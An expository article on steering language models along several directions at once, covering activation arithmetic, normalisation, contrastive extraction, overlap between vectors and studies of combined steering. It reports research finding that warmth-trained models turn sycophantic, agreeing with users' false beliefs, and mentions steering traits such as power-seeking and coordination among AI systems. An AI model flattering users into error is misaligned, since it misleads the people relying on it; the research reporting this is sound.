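# Steering a language model along several orthogonal directions to balance competing objectives

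## What activation steering is and why objectives compete

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state partway through the computation. This can make the output more cheerful, more truthful or shorter, for example. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Steering one behaviour this way is fairly simple, but steering several at once is harder because changing one often changes another.

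A therapy assistant should be warm towards patients but not sycophantic, meaning that it shouldn't agree with them just because they want agreement. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who feels low and wants to cheer up with ice cream. Steering the model towards sycophancy alone makes it agree and drop the warnings. Adding warmth makes it agree and comfort the patient. Keeping the warmth but removing the sycophancy makes it weigh the drawbacks and suggest something healthier, while still being understanding. This last reply is the goal, but it is hard to get because warmth and sycophancy tend to rise and fall together.

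The same coupling appears when developers train for warmth instead of steering for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on real conversations whose replies GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. Wrong answers on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one illustration, the warm model agrees with a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat. Training on cold rewrites of the same conversations left accuracy about the same or improved it, which suggests that the added errors came from warmth rather than from retraining.

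### What a steering vector acts on

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is called its activation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running activation the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Those outputs come from attention, which moves information between tokens, and from small neural networks (MLPs) that process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible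 next token.

This additive design makes steering possible. A vector that a researcher adds enters the sum just as a layer's output does, and every later layer receives the total.

### The arithmetic, in two dimensions

Take an activation with only two entries, h = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the dot product h·u is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. Because u has length 1, this number is also how far h extends in the direction of u. The projection of h onto u is therefore 3u = (3, 0). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0, 4), the part of h perpendicular to u.

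Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, here 3/(5×1) = 0.6. It doesn't depend on length, so (30, 40) has the same cosine similarity with u as (3, 4) does. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is 0, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that warmth lies along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Pushing an activation two units away from sycophancy changes it by (−1.6, −1.2), which also lowers its warmth coordinate by 1.6. This unintended change is a simple case of interference, and avoiding it is the first reason to use orthogonal directions. If sycophancy lay along (0, 1), orthogonal to warmth, the same push would leave the warmth coordinate unchanged.

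Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* that a model's activation space with 4,096 dimensions has enough room for the steering vectors of a handful of attributes to be mutually orthogonal. However, vectors that represent meaningful attributes may not turn out to be orthogonal.

### Adding a vector, and the alternatives

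The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the attribute. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained v by contrasting the activations that a pair of prompts produced. With v = (1, 0) and α = 3, the activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). The addition usually happens in the residual stream at one chosen layer, for all tokens or a selection of them, each time the model runs. To steer two attributes in the plainest way, one adds two such terms.

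Directional ablation removes a direction from an activation h by computing h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u has length 1. If u is (1, 0), this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes however much of the direction each activation contains. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that Arditi and colleagues used the same array of numbers for both operations in their work on how models refuse requests, though its length mattered only when they added it.

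Prompting changes the model's input text without intervening in its computation. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, which takes more compute, and the change lasts until someone replaces the weights.

### The rescaling step before each layer

A layer does not read the residual stream raw. In many current models it first applies RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of an earlier method, LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of all n entries and multiplies it by a learned gain gᵢ:

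output entry i = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n)

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that this step was unnecessary, and their versions without it performed about as well and cut running time by 7% to 64%.

For (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, about 3.54, so with all gains at 1 the layer receives roughly (0.85, 1.13). It would receive the same values for (30, 40), because rescaling the input doesn't change the output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. The layer therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length.

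This normalization affects steering in two ways. First, a push of a given size turns a short activation a lot and a long one only slightly, so the effect of a given α depends on the activation it acts on. Second, a push along one direction also changes the layer's input along perpendicular directions. Pushing (3, 4) to (6, 4) raises the root mean square to about 5.10, so the layer receives (1.18, 0.78). The second entry is still 4 in the stream, but the layer now receives it as 0.78 instead of 1.13.

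### Behaviours as directions: a hypothesis

Steering toward warmth can work only if the model has a direction that represents warmth. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, describe it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some space. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a more testable version, in which the dot product of an activation with the direction should increase steadily with the degree to which the property is present. An activation can score highly on many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input whose activation does so on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

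Some theory also supports the hope that these directions are orthogonal. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction, in which ordinary training favours linear representations and can leave independent concepts almost orthogonal. But most of the pairs that people want to separate are not independent. Ibrahim and colleagues expected trouble with warmth because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others.

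The hypothesis is still unproven, and Yao and colleagues argue that it covers a family of different claims. One is that adding a vector produces a behaviour, and another is that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can detect it. Steering vectors and probes are easy to confuse because software stores them as arrays of the same size, but success at detection doesn't guarantee success at steering. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites personality research by Frising and Balcells, who found directions that worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors. Some properties may not have a single direction. For example, models can represent days and months as circles, which take two dimensions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure with capitulation, or giving way when a user pushes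 back, which is close to the therapy case.

Yao and colleagues also object to taking cosine similarity at face value, because it assumes a particular geometry. Inside attention, for instance, the model compares vectors called queries and keys. One can stretch the queries and shrink the keys to match, in different proportions along different axes, which changes the angles but leaves the model's output identical. We therefore can't learn anything about the model itself from those angles. This rescaling doesn't apply to the residual stream, and the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe, which also leave the output unchanged, preserve angles. It is therefore reasonable to measure the angle between two steering vectors in the stream, though that angle may or may not predict how steering affects the text.

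### Two kinds of conflict

Raising one attribute can lower another for two reasons. Their directions may overlap inside the model, as in the 0.8 example above. In that case, an answer that meets both goals exists, but steering toward one attribute also shifts the other. Alternatively, the goals may be incompatible in the answer itself. For example, a two-sentence reply cannot list every known interaction of a drug. Similarly, if a patient wants to hear that skipping medication is fine and takes anything else as coldness, no reply can seem warm to that patient at that moment without agreeing.

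Making two steering directions orthogonal removes only the overlap between them. This lets us adjust the model's activations along each direction separately, but it cannot produce a text that satisfies contradictory demands.

A rough test of whether two objectives can both be met is whether a competent person could write a reply that meets them. Nguyen and colleagues use the prompt "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model whose only objective is helpfulness may accept the premise and give a biased reply, while one whose only objective is avoiding bias may decline to answer. A person could write a reply that informs the reader and questions the premise, and their steered model produced roughly that. The ice-cream reply also passes the test. Even when a good reply is possible, steering may not find it.

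Warmth and sycophancy probably involve some of each kind. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people do soften hard truths to protect a relationship. They leave open whether training can preserve both warmth and accuracy, and suggest trying examples of honest disagreement from skilled therapists. Ogasawara and colleagues recovered part of the warmth lost to anti-sycophancy steering, and they believe that some of the remaining loss is intrinsic to the two traits. That is hard to establish from the remaining loss alone, because they also believe that some of their examples show both traits at once, which could cause a loss too.

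Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, raise the same issue about another side effect of warmth training, weaker resistance to prompts that try to extract harmful output. To test whether empathy itself or the training data causes this weakness, they rewrote the data so that disagreeable users receive warm, de-escalating replies, which breaks the usual link between being kind and going along with the user.

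### The sideways-push picture

Orthogonal steering is based on the idea that a push moves the activation along one direction and leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. This fits the account by Elhage and colleagues, in which information stays in its part of the residual stream until some layer deletes it, and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) can write to separate parts without interacting. However, they developed that account on attention-only models with at most two layers, and they left out normalisation. They also saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote.

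The picture contains two claims:

1. Perpendicular content survives a push. After steering for warmth, the model still knows and can do what it could before.
2. Perpendicular pushes do not disturb each other. Steering sycophancy down has the same effect whether or not someone is also steering warmth up.

Both claims are true by arithmetic at the steered layer. Moving (3, 4) to (6, 4) leaves the 4 unchanged, and a second push along (0, 1) would leave the 6 unchanged. The claims are stronger, and could be false, when they are about what the later layers do with the result. Nguyen and colleagues make the second claim in this stronger sense when they argue that orthogonal vectors keep an intervention on one attribute from affecting others.

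Two orthogonal pushes can change each other's effects when the result passes through even a single artificial neuron. Suppose the neuron adds the two entries of a vector, subtracts 8, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For (3, 4) it outputs 0. A push of 3 along the first axis gives (6, 4) and an output of 2, and a push of 3 along the second gives (3, 7) and also an output of 2. Both pushes together give (6, 7) and an output of 5, which is more than the 4 we get by adding their separate effects.

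## Finding the directions and measuring their overlap

How much two steering vectors interfere with each other depends first on their directions, which depend on how a researcher obtained them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method that much later work builds on.

### The extraction recipe

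CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the attribute and one that doesn't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness: would the model prefer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now? The researcher writes the question out twice, ends one copy with "B" and the other with "A", runs the model on both, and records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. Subtracting the "A" activation from the "B" activation gives one activation difference. The steering vector is the average over N such pairs:

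v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here a_L(p, c) is the activation at layer L for question p with answer c, and the plus and minus signs mark the answers with and without the attribute. The result equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones.

The two copies differ only in their last letter, so most of the information about the question's topic cancels out of their activations. The letter doesn't cancel within a pair, so Ogasawara and colleagues randomly assign whether the matching answer is A or B. Averaging over hundreds of pairs also removes noise that would remain with a single pair of prompts, as in the earlier method by Turner and colleagues.

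Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying every one. At each layer, they added and subtracted the vector and measured the effect on 50 questions that they had not used to extract it. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which has 32 layers. In the 13-billion version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. There is little to extract from much earlier layers, because positive and negative examples began to form separate clusters only about a third of the way through the model. For refusal, the clusters appeared suddenly at layer 10.

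This search may have favoured some layers over others, because it used the same multiplier at every layer although activations grow longer with depth. It also used the same 50 questions to pick the layer and to report the effect. A stricter design would use separate sets of questions for extracting the vector, choosing the settings and running the final test.

Researchers who steer open-ended replies often build the contrast from instructions instead of answer letters. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) is a method that rotates activations inside a subspace shared by all the attributes. The researchers put a positive or a negative instruction before the same neutral question and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They used up to 150 pairs per attribute.

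The choice of prompt format and token position greatly changes the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven prompt formats. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format steered clearly better than the rest. Braun attributes the low values partly to the different computations needed to produce an answer letter and the token after it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 and equivalent effects on behaviour. Vectors should therefore be extracted with the same format, position and layer before they are compared, because otherwise their cosine partly reflects the difference in method.

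A steering vector takes roughly 150 pairs to stabilize. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of a 500-pair set and compared them with the vector from the full set. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate stability because each subset was part of the full set. Stability doesn't guarantee good steering. Vectors from formats that included instructions stabilized with as few as 10 pairs but steered no better.

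### Lengths

Before combining vectors, one should measure the length of each and the cosine similarity of each pair. Ghasemi and colleagues did both in Llama-3.2-3B. For personality traits such as deception, humour and empathy, the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. This ratio fell to 1.4 at layer 14 and rose to 1.6 at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth.

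Adding a vector of length 2.8 to a perpendicular vector of length 1, with the same multiplier on both, gives a sum that has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter one. The sum therefore steers mostly toward the longer vector's trait, even though the two directions don't overlap.

Panickssery and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the vectors across all the behaviours in their study. Ogasawara and colleagues object that the scale for one trait then depends on which others are in the group. For example, including sycophancy can change how strongly the model responds to a wealth-seeking vector. They instead store each vector as a direction of length 1 together with its original length, so that neither depends on the other traits.

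### Cosines, and how large is large

Ghasemi and colleagues measured the cosines between vectors for five conversational tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) at layer 14. The cosine was −0.45 for concise and expert, and 0.46 for casual and empathetic. Adding the concise and expert vectors at length 1 gives a sum that extends only 0.55 along each of them, which weakens the steering toward each tone by almost half. For casual and empathetic, the sum extends 1.46 along each vector, so the steering toward both tones is stronger than intended.

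Two unrelated directions could easily have a cosine of 0.45 in two dimensions, but this is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is that vector's first entry. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

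In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a range of 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions and reports that anything beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from 0. A cosine of 0.4 in 4,096 dimensions is more than 25 standard deviations from 0.

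This test can show that two directions are related, but not that the relation matters for steering. A cosine of 0.1 passes easily, yet pushing the activation one unit along one vector moves it only 0.1 units along the other. There is no agreed threshold for concern. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) treats only pairs with a cosine above 0.5 as strongly overlapping. It adopted this rule after removing all the overlap between personality traits made steering much weaker.

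The overlap between related traits can be well above that threshold. Ogasawara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. Ghasemi and colleagues compared 13 traits and found small cosines for most pairs, but a cosine of 0.76 between deception and dishonesty.

Cosines also depend on the layer. The directions for the same two tones can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the relevant cosine is the one at the layer being steered. Steering at a layer with less overlap is an option only if the vectors still work there.

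In the 13-trait results, the directions for honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of about −0.52. The formula would have given −1 if the prompts for the two traits had been exact mirror images, with the same questions, so at least part of the difference from −1 must come from how the researchers wrote the prompts.

### Overlap that comes from the examples

The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the positive and negative examples, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose that warmth and sycophancy have perpendicular directions w and s inside the model, each of length 1. If the warm examples are also somewhat more sycophantic than the cold ones, the extraction gives

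v_warm = w + q·s

where q is the size of the leak. The cosine of this vector with s is q/√(1 + q²). For q = 0.5 that comes to 0.45, about the size of the casual–empathetic overlap, even though the model's own directions don't overlap at all.

Some of the overlap between directions in *ORBIT* may come from the wording of its tone prompts. The casual pair of prompts contrasts a friendly, conversational reply with a stiff, bureaucratic one, and the empathetic pair contrasts warmth with a cold, clinical manner, so both pairs vary friendliness. The expert and concise prompts both affect length, because the first specifies advanced terminology and research citations, which take up space, and the second specifies as few words as possible. Ghasemi and colleagues didn't separate overlap in the prompts from overlap in the model, so their cosines could reflect either.

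The most direct check is to rate each trait's examples for the other trait. If people or a separate model rate the warm examples as more sycophantic than the cold ones, the warmth vector probably contains some sycophancy. The remedy is to include equal numbers of warm replies that agree and disagree, and to do the same for cold replies. Average sycophancy is then the same in the warm and cold replies, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Cheung and Yang's rewritten training data breaks up a similar pairing. If the cosine between the two vectors stays high after balancing, the overlap more likely comes from the model than from the data.

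Overlap can also come from material that the two datasets share. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tests for this in a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers first built emotion directions from recordings of the same ten speakers, then rebuilt each direction from half of the speakers and compared it with directions from the other half. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. The equivalent for text is to build the two vectors from different questions.

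The same split provides a more realistic baseline than random directions, because it measures how closely two estimates of the same direction match. The anger direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. Since 0.60 is close to the highest value these data could give, the two emotions were almost indistinguishable. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. The steering results matched these margins, since steering reached its target for sadness but not for the emotions with narrow margins. This evidence comes from only one speech model, but the check takes little work and applies to any pair of attributes.

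### Signs of an unreliable vector

A steering vector can still steer badly even if it has a sensible length and doesn't overlap with the others. Braun and colleagues tested CAA on 36 datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes, using Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. They extracted each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. With and without steering, they measured the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer.

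All seven prompt formats moved this measure the right way on average, but steering moved it the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset, and at 50% the vector does no better than chance.

Two properties of the extraction data predicted which vectors would do badly. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. For example, the invented differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a mean of (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) are just as long, but their mean is only (1, 0) and the cosines fall to 0.45, so the mean describes neither pair well.

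The other property is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. Braun projected the activations onto it and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

If the two groups centre on 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each gives a d′ of 4 and very little overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. Higher values of either measure were associated with larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

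Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. Better prompts didn't fix the problem. With each of the seven prompt formats, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of all test questions. The questions could also be a cause, since every format used the same ones.

Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction was available, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear boundary can almost always split the data perfectly, whatever the labels.

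The main result extends beyond one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. It correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and directional agreement did nearly as well. The pooled correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between layers, so it isn't just a result of some layers steering poorly on every dataset.

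They also created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how well CAA recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but was unrelated to how much the true directions overlapped. We therefore can't tell from good ratios for warmth and sycophancy whether the two vectors will interfere, and we need to measure their cosine separately.

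*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to conflict with this. Across 50 behaviours, it found that the size of the difference between positive and negative activations had no meaningful relationship with how strongly the steered outputs showed the trait. That study didn't divide the size by the variation within each group, which may explain the disagreement. It also scored the model's outputs for the trait, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice scores. For an assistant that writes whole replies, low agreement or poor separation is a good reason to rebuild a vector, but high values can't replace testing its replies.

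### Results that don't carry over to other models

A steering method that works on one model may fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods, none of them CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa compares the model's word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, which is meant to bring out factual knowledge. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task, such as translating words, into a vector that researchers insert into the activations.

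The original DoLa study tested only first-generation Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that models often answer with common falsehoods, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa raised the share of probability on correct answers from 0.41 to 0.52 for Llama 7B. The original study had reported 0.64, using a calculation that could favour or penalise longer answers. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model also improved, from 0.37 to 0.52, but Llama 3 8B's score didn't change and Qwen 2 72B's fell from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models they inspected, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer did little to help DoLa distinguish them.

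Function vectors are closer to CAA because they also add a vector to the activations at one layer. Their results varied widely between models as well, even after a search over every layer and strengths from 0.5 to 64. CAA may not be equally fragile, but much of the detailed evidence on it comes from Llama 2, and success there is only a modest reason to expect success in another model family.

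## Adding the vectors together, and when that is enough

The simplest way to steer several attributes is to extract one vector for each and add them all to the activation:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_K v_K

Adding the vectors together takes no training, and replacing one attribute with another changes only one term in the sum. It is the first thing to try, and more elaborate methods are worth using only if they work better.

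### Three ways a sum goes wrong

Ghasemi and colleagues describe three problems with the plain sum: long vectors dominate it, opposed vectors cancel, and similar vectors push too far. All three follow from one formula. If two vectors have lengths L₁ and L₂ and a cosine of c, their sum moves the activation along the first vector's direction by

α₁L₁ + α₂L₂c

The first term is the push we chose. The second is whatever the other vector adds or takes away.

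When a long vector dominates, the reply mostly shows that vector's attribute. If a humour vector is much longer than an empathy vector and both have the same multiplier, a grieving user may get jokes with little sympathy. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 makes the pushes equal in size, but they can still have very different effects on the text.

The vectors partly cancel when c is negative. If the pushes are equal, the reply typically differs little from the unsteered one. If they are unequal, an attribute can reverse. For example, the concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45. With both vectors at length 1 and strengths of 1 for concise and 3 for expert, the net push toward concise is 1 − 3×0.45 = −0.35, so the reply may get longer even though the concise vector has a positive multiplier.

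Adding similar vectors pushes the activation too far along each one, and the excess grows with the number of vectors. If K vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of c with one another, adding them at strength 1 moves the activation 1 + (K − 1)c along each. For three vectors with cosines of 0.8, that is 2.6 times the intended push. The attributes first become exaggerated, and then the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The three attributes also become hard to tell apart, because the sum has a cosine of 0.93 with each vector and mostly pushes toward what they share.

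Lower strengths can fix overshoot, but changing one strength alters the push along every overlapping direction. Trying four layers and five strengths takes 20 runs for one attribute, 400 for every combination of two and 8,000 for three. Researchers therefore usually tune each vector alone and hope that the settings still work in combination. (For vectors at the same layer, some algebra can replace part of this search, as the next section explains.)

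It also helps to run each vector alone at the layer and strength it has in the sum. If an attribute still doesn't change, the problem is its vector or its settings rather than interference from the other vectors.

### One merged vector or several layers

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots ran an early test of summation on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used five behaviours: myopia (preferring a reward now to a better one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They extracted a CAA vector for each from 500 multiple-choice questions and searched for its best layer and strength. They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways, by taking the sum or the mean, weighting the vectors by their best strengths or not, and adding or subtracting the result.

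When the vectors were merged, only myopia still shifted substantially in the intended direction, and even that effect was erratic. Adding the weighted sum raised myopia more than the myopia vector alone did, but subtracting the sum also raised myopia. For immigration, the merged vectors generally had the opposite of the intended effect. Some merges made the model give almost the same answer to every question.

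These results are somewhat weaker evidence against summation than they look. The sycophancy vector barely changed sycophancy even by itself, so its failure when merged is not evidence about merging. Half of the merges averaged the five vectors, which reduces each to a fifth of its strength, so we would expect weak effects there even without interference.

The researchers had more success when they kept the vectors separate and added one at each layer from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as when steered alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and less reliably. At an overall strength of 1 in either direction, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

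Van der Weij and colleagues think that separate layers work better because each vector's pattern is disturbed less. That can't be the full explanation, because the residual stream accumulates everything added to it. After layer 15, the activation contains all five vectors, except for anything the layers in between have undone. The researchers also tried 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors but only one for each merge, so the advantage of separate layers may come partly from the wider search.

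Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, applied the idea of separate layers and reported clearer success. They built each vector from the difference between requests with and without an instruction, such as "Format the output as JSON". In the small model Phi-3 Mini, they combined format instructions with a length instruction, and lowercase writing with a ban on a particular word. With each combination, the model followed both instructions more often. They expect more trouble with conflicting instructions. The ones they tested mostly didn't conflict, since a reply can easily be both short and in JSON.

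The way they set the strength for format instructions may also have helped. They measured how far activations typically extend along the vector when the prompt contains the instruction, then added only the shortfall. If the typical value is 5 and the current activation is at 4, they add 1. When another vector has already moved the activation in the same direction, this rule adds less, so it protects against overshoot, unlike a fixed α. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) had also found that the best settings depend on the property, and they adjusted the strength as the model generated text.

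Each vector also needs its own test before it goes into a sum. In the banned-word example, a vector built from instructions to avoid the word made it more likely. Stolfo and colleagues instead built a vector from instructions to include the word and subtracted it.

### Low cosines are not enough

If overlap causes the trouble, vectors with cosines near 0 should combine well. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, using four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One combination steered the model to answer English questions briefly in another language. They rescaled the vectors to length 1 and chose each one's layer and strength from tests that steered a single attribute. They added the language vector about a fifth of the way through the model and the conciseness vector just before the middle.

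Their score was the harmonic mean of three measures: how often the reply was in the right language, how much shorter it was than an unsteered reply, and how relevant it was. A harmonic mean is low if any one measure is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

Average scores for steering toward a language and conciseness together were generally lower than for asking for both in the prompt. Results also varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst. The researchers list as a success one reply to a question about how vaccines work and what herd immunity is, but the reply is a single line of faulty German that doesn't mention herd immunity. Some of this loss may come from a conflict between the goals themselves, since a very short reply has little room for a two-part answer.

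The cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was close to 0 at most depths and slightly positive in later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains some of the variation. The cosine tended to be further from 0 where adding a second attribute hurt most, but they call this evidence preliminary.

That explanation is uncertain for two reasons. The overlap appeared in later layers, but the researchers added both vectors in the first half of the model. The overlap was also larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens. The conciseness measure counts tokens, so a reply in such a language gets a worse score for the same content, whether or not the vectors interfere.

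*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, is harder to reconcile with the idea that low cosines are sufficient. It combined nine languages with 14 behavioural settings, such as funny or serious, in nine models. On average, the plain sum with constant strengths scored 49.6 out of 100, prompting scored 72.4, and a method that trains a gate for each vector scored 82.5. The sum's scores varied widely by language. When the target was English, it scored 70.6, close to prompting at 73.3, but for Arabic it scored only 26.5, while prompting scored 69.2.

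The steering directions in this study had low cosine similarity to one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined vector's length was on average 0.74 times the sum of the separate vectors' lengths, close to the √2/2, or about 0.71, that two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give. It therefore seems unlikely that the vectors cancelled or reinforced each other much where the researchers added them.

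Adding the vectors together also damaged the model's general abilities. Gurgurov and colleagues tested two Llama models on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 62.3% with one vector, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three.

However, this was an unusually harsh version of summation, because the researchers added every vector at every layer, using strengths tuned for each attribute separately. In a 32-layer model with two attributes, that makes 64 additions to the same residual stream. Even small pushes in perpendicular directions can add up to a large change.

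### When the activations grow too long

In the preprint *GEMS*, Deng (2026) tries to separate the growth in length from interference between directions. Deng extracted vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism from prompts about a public relations crisis. Their pairwise cosines were high, between 0.74 and 0.87. Deng then added all three vectors at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B.

With no limit on the sum of the vectors, activations grew to as much as 3.4 times their normal length. On one test prompt, the probability of the model's most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. A memo about a cancelled project turned into phrases such as "self-moralizing certainties of self-vulnerability".

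A long push does so much harm partly because the normalization before each layer shrinks the content that was there before steering along with the push. If the push makes the activation 3.4 times its usual length, the next layer receives the original content at roughly 29% (1/3.4) of its usual size.

Deng measured interference by taking the cosine similarity between the final layer's activation and each steering direction. The similarities were 0.64 to 0.66 with each vector applied alone and 0.38 to 0.43 with all three applied together. Deng attributes the drop to overlap between the vectors, arguing that the part they share builds up and crowds out what is distinctive about each.

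This explanation is incomplete. As calculated above, the sum of three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 points almost the same way as each of them, so the loss must come at least partly from how the model responds to the added vector. This test also didn't hold the activation's length constant, so it can't separate the effect of overlap between the vectors from the effect of a longer activation.

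Deng's comparison of different versions of the method is more informative. The full version makes the vectors perpendicular, adds them to the output of attention rather than to the whole layer's output, and rescales the result to its original length. Deng tested the versions on 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 |
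| Plain sum | 2 of 50 |
| Full method | 49 of 50 |
| Full method, vectors not made perpendicular | 46 of 50 |
| Full method, applied to the whole layer's output | 2 of 50 |

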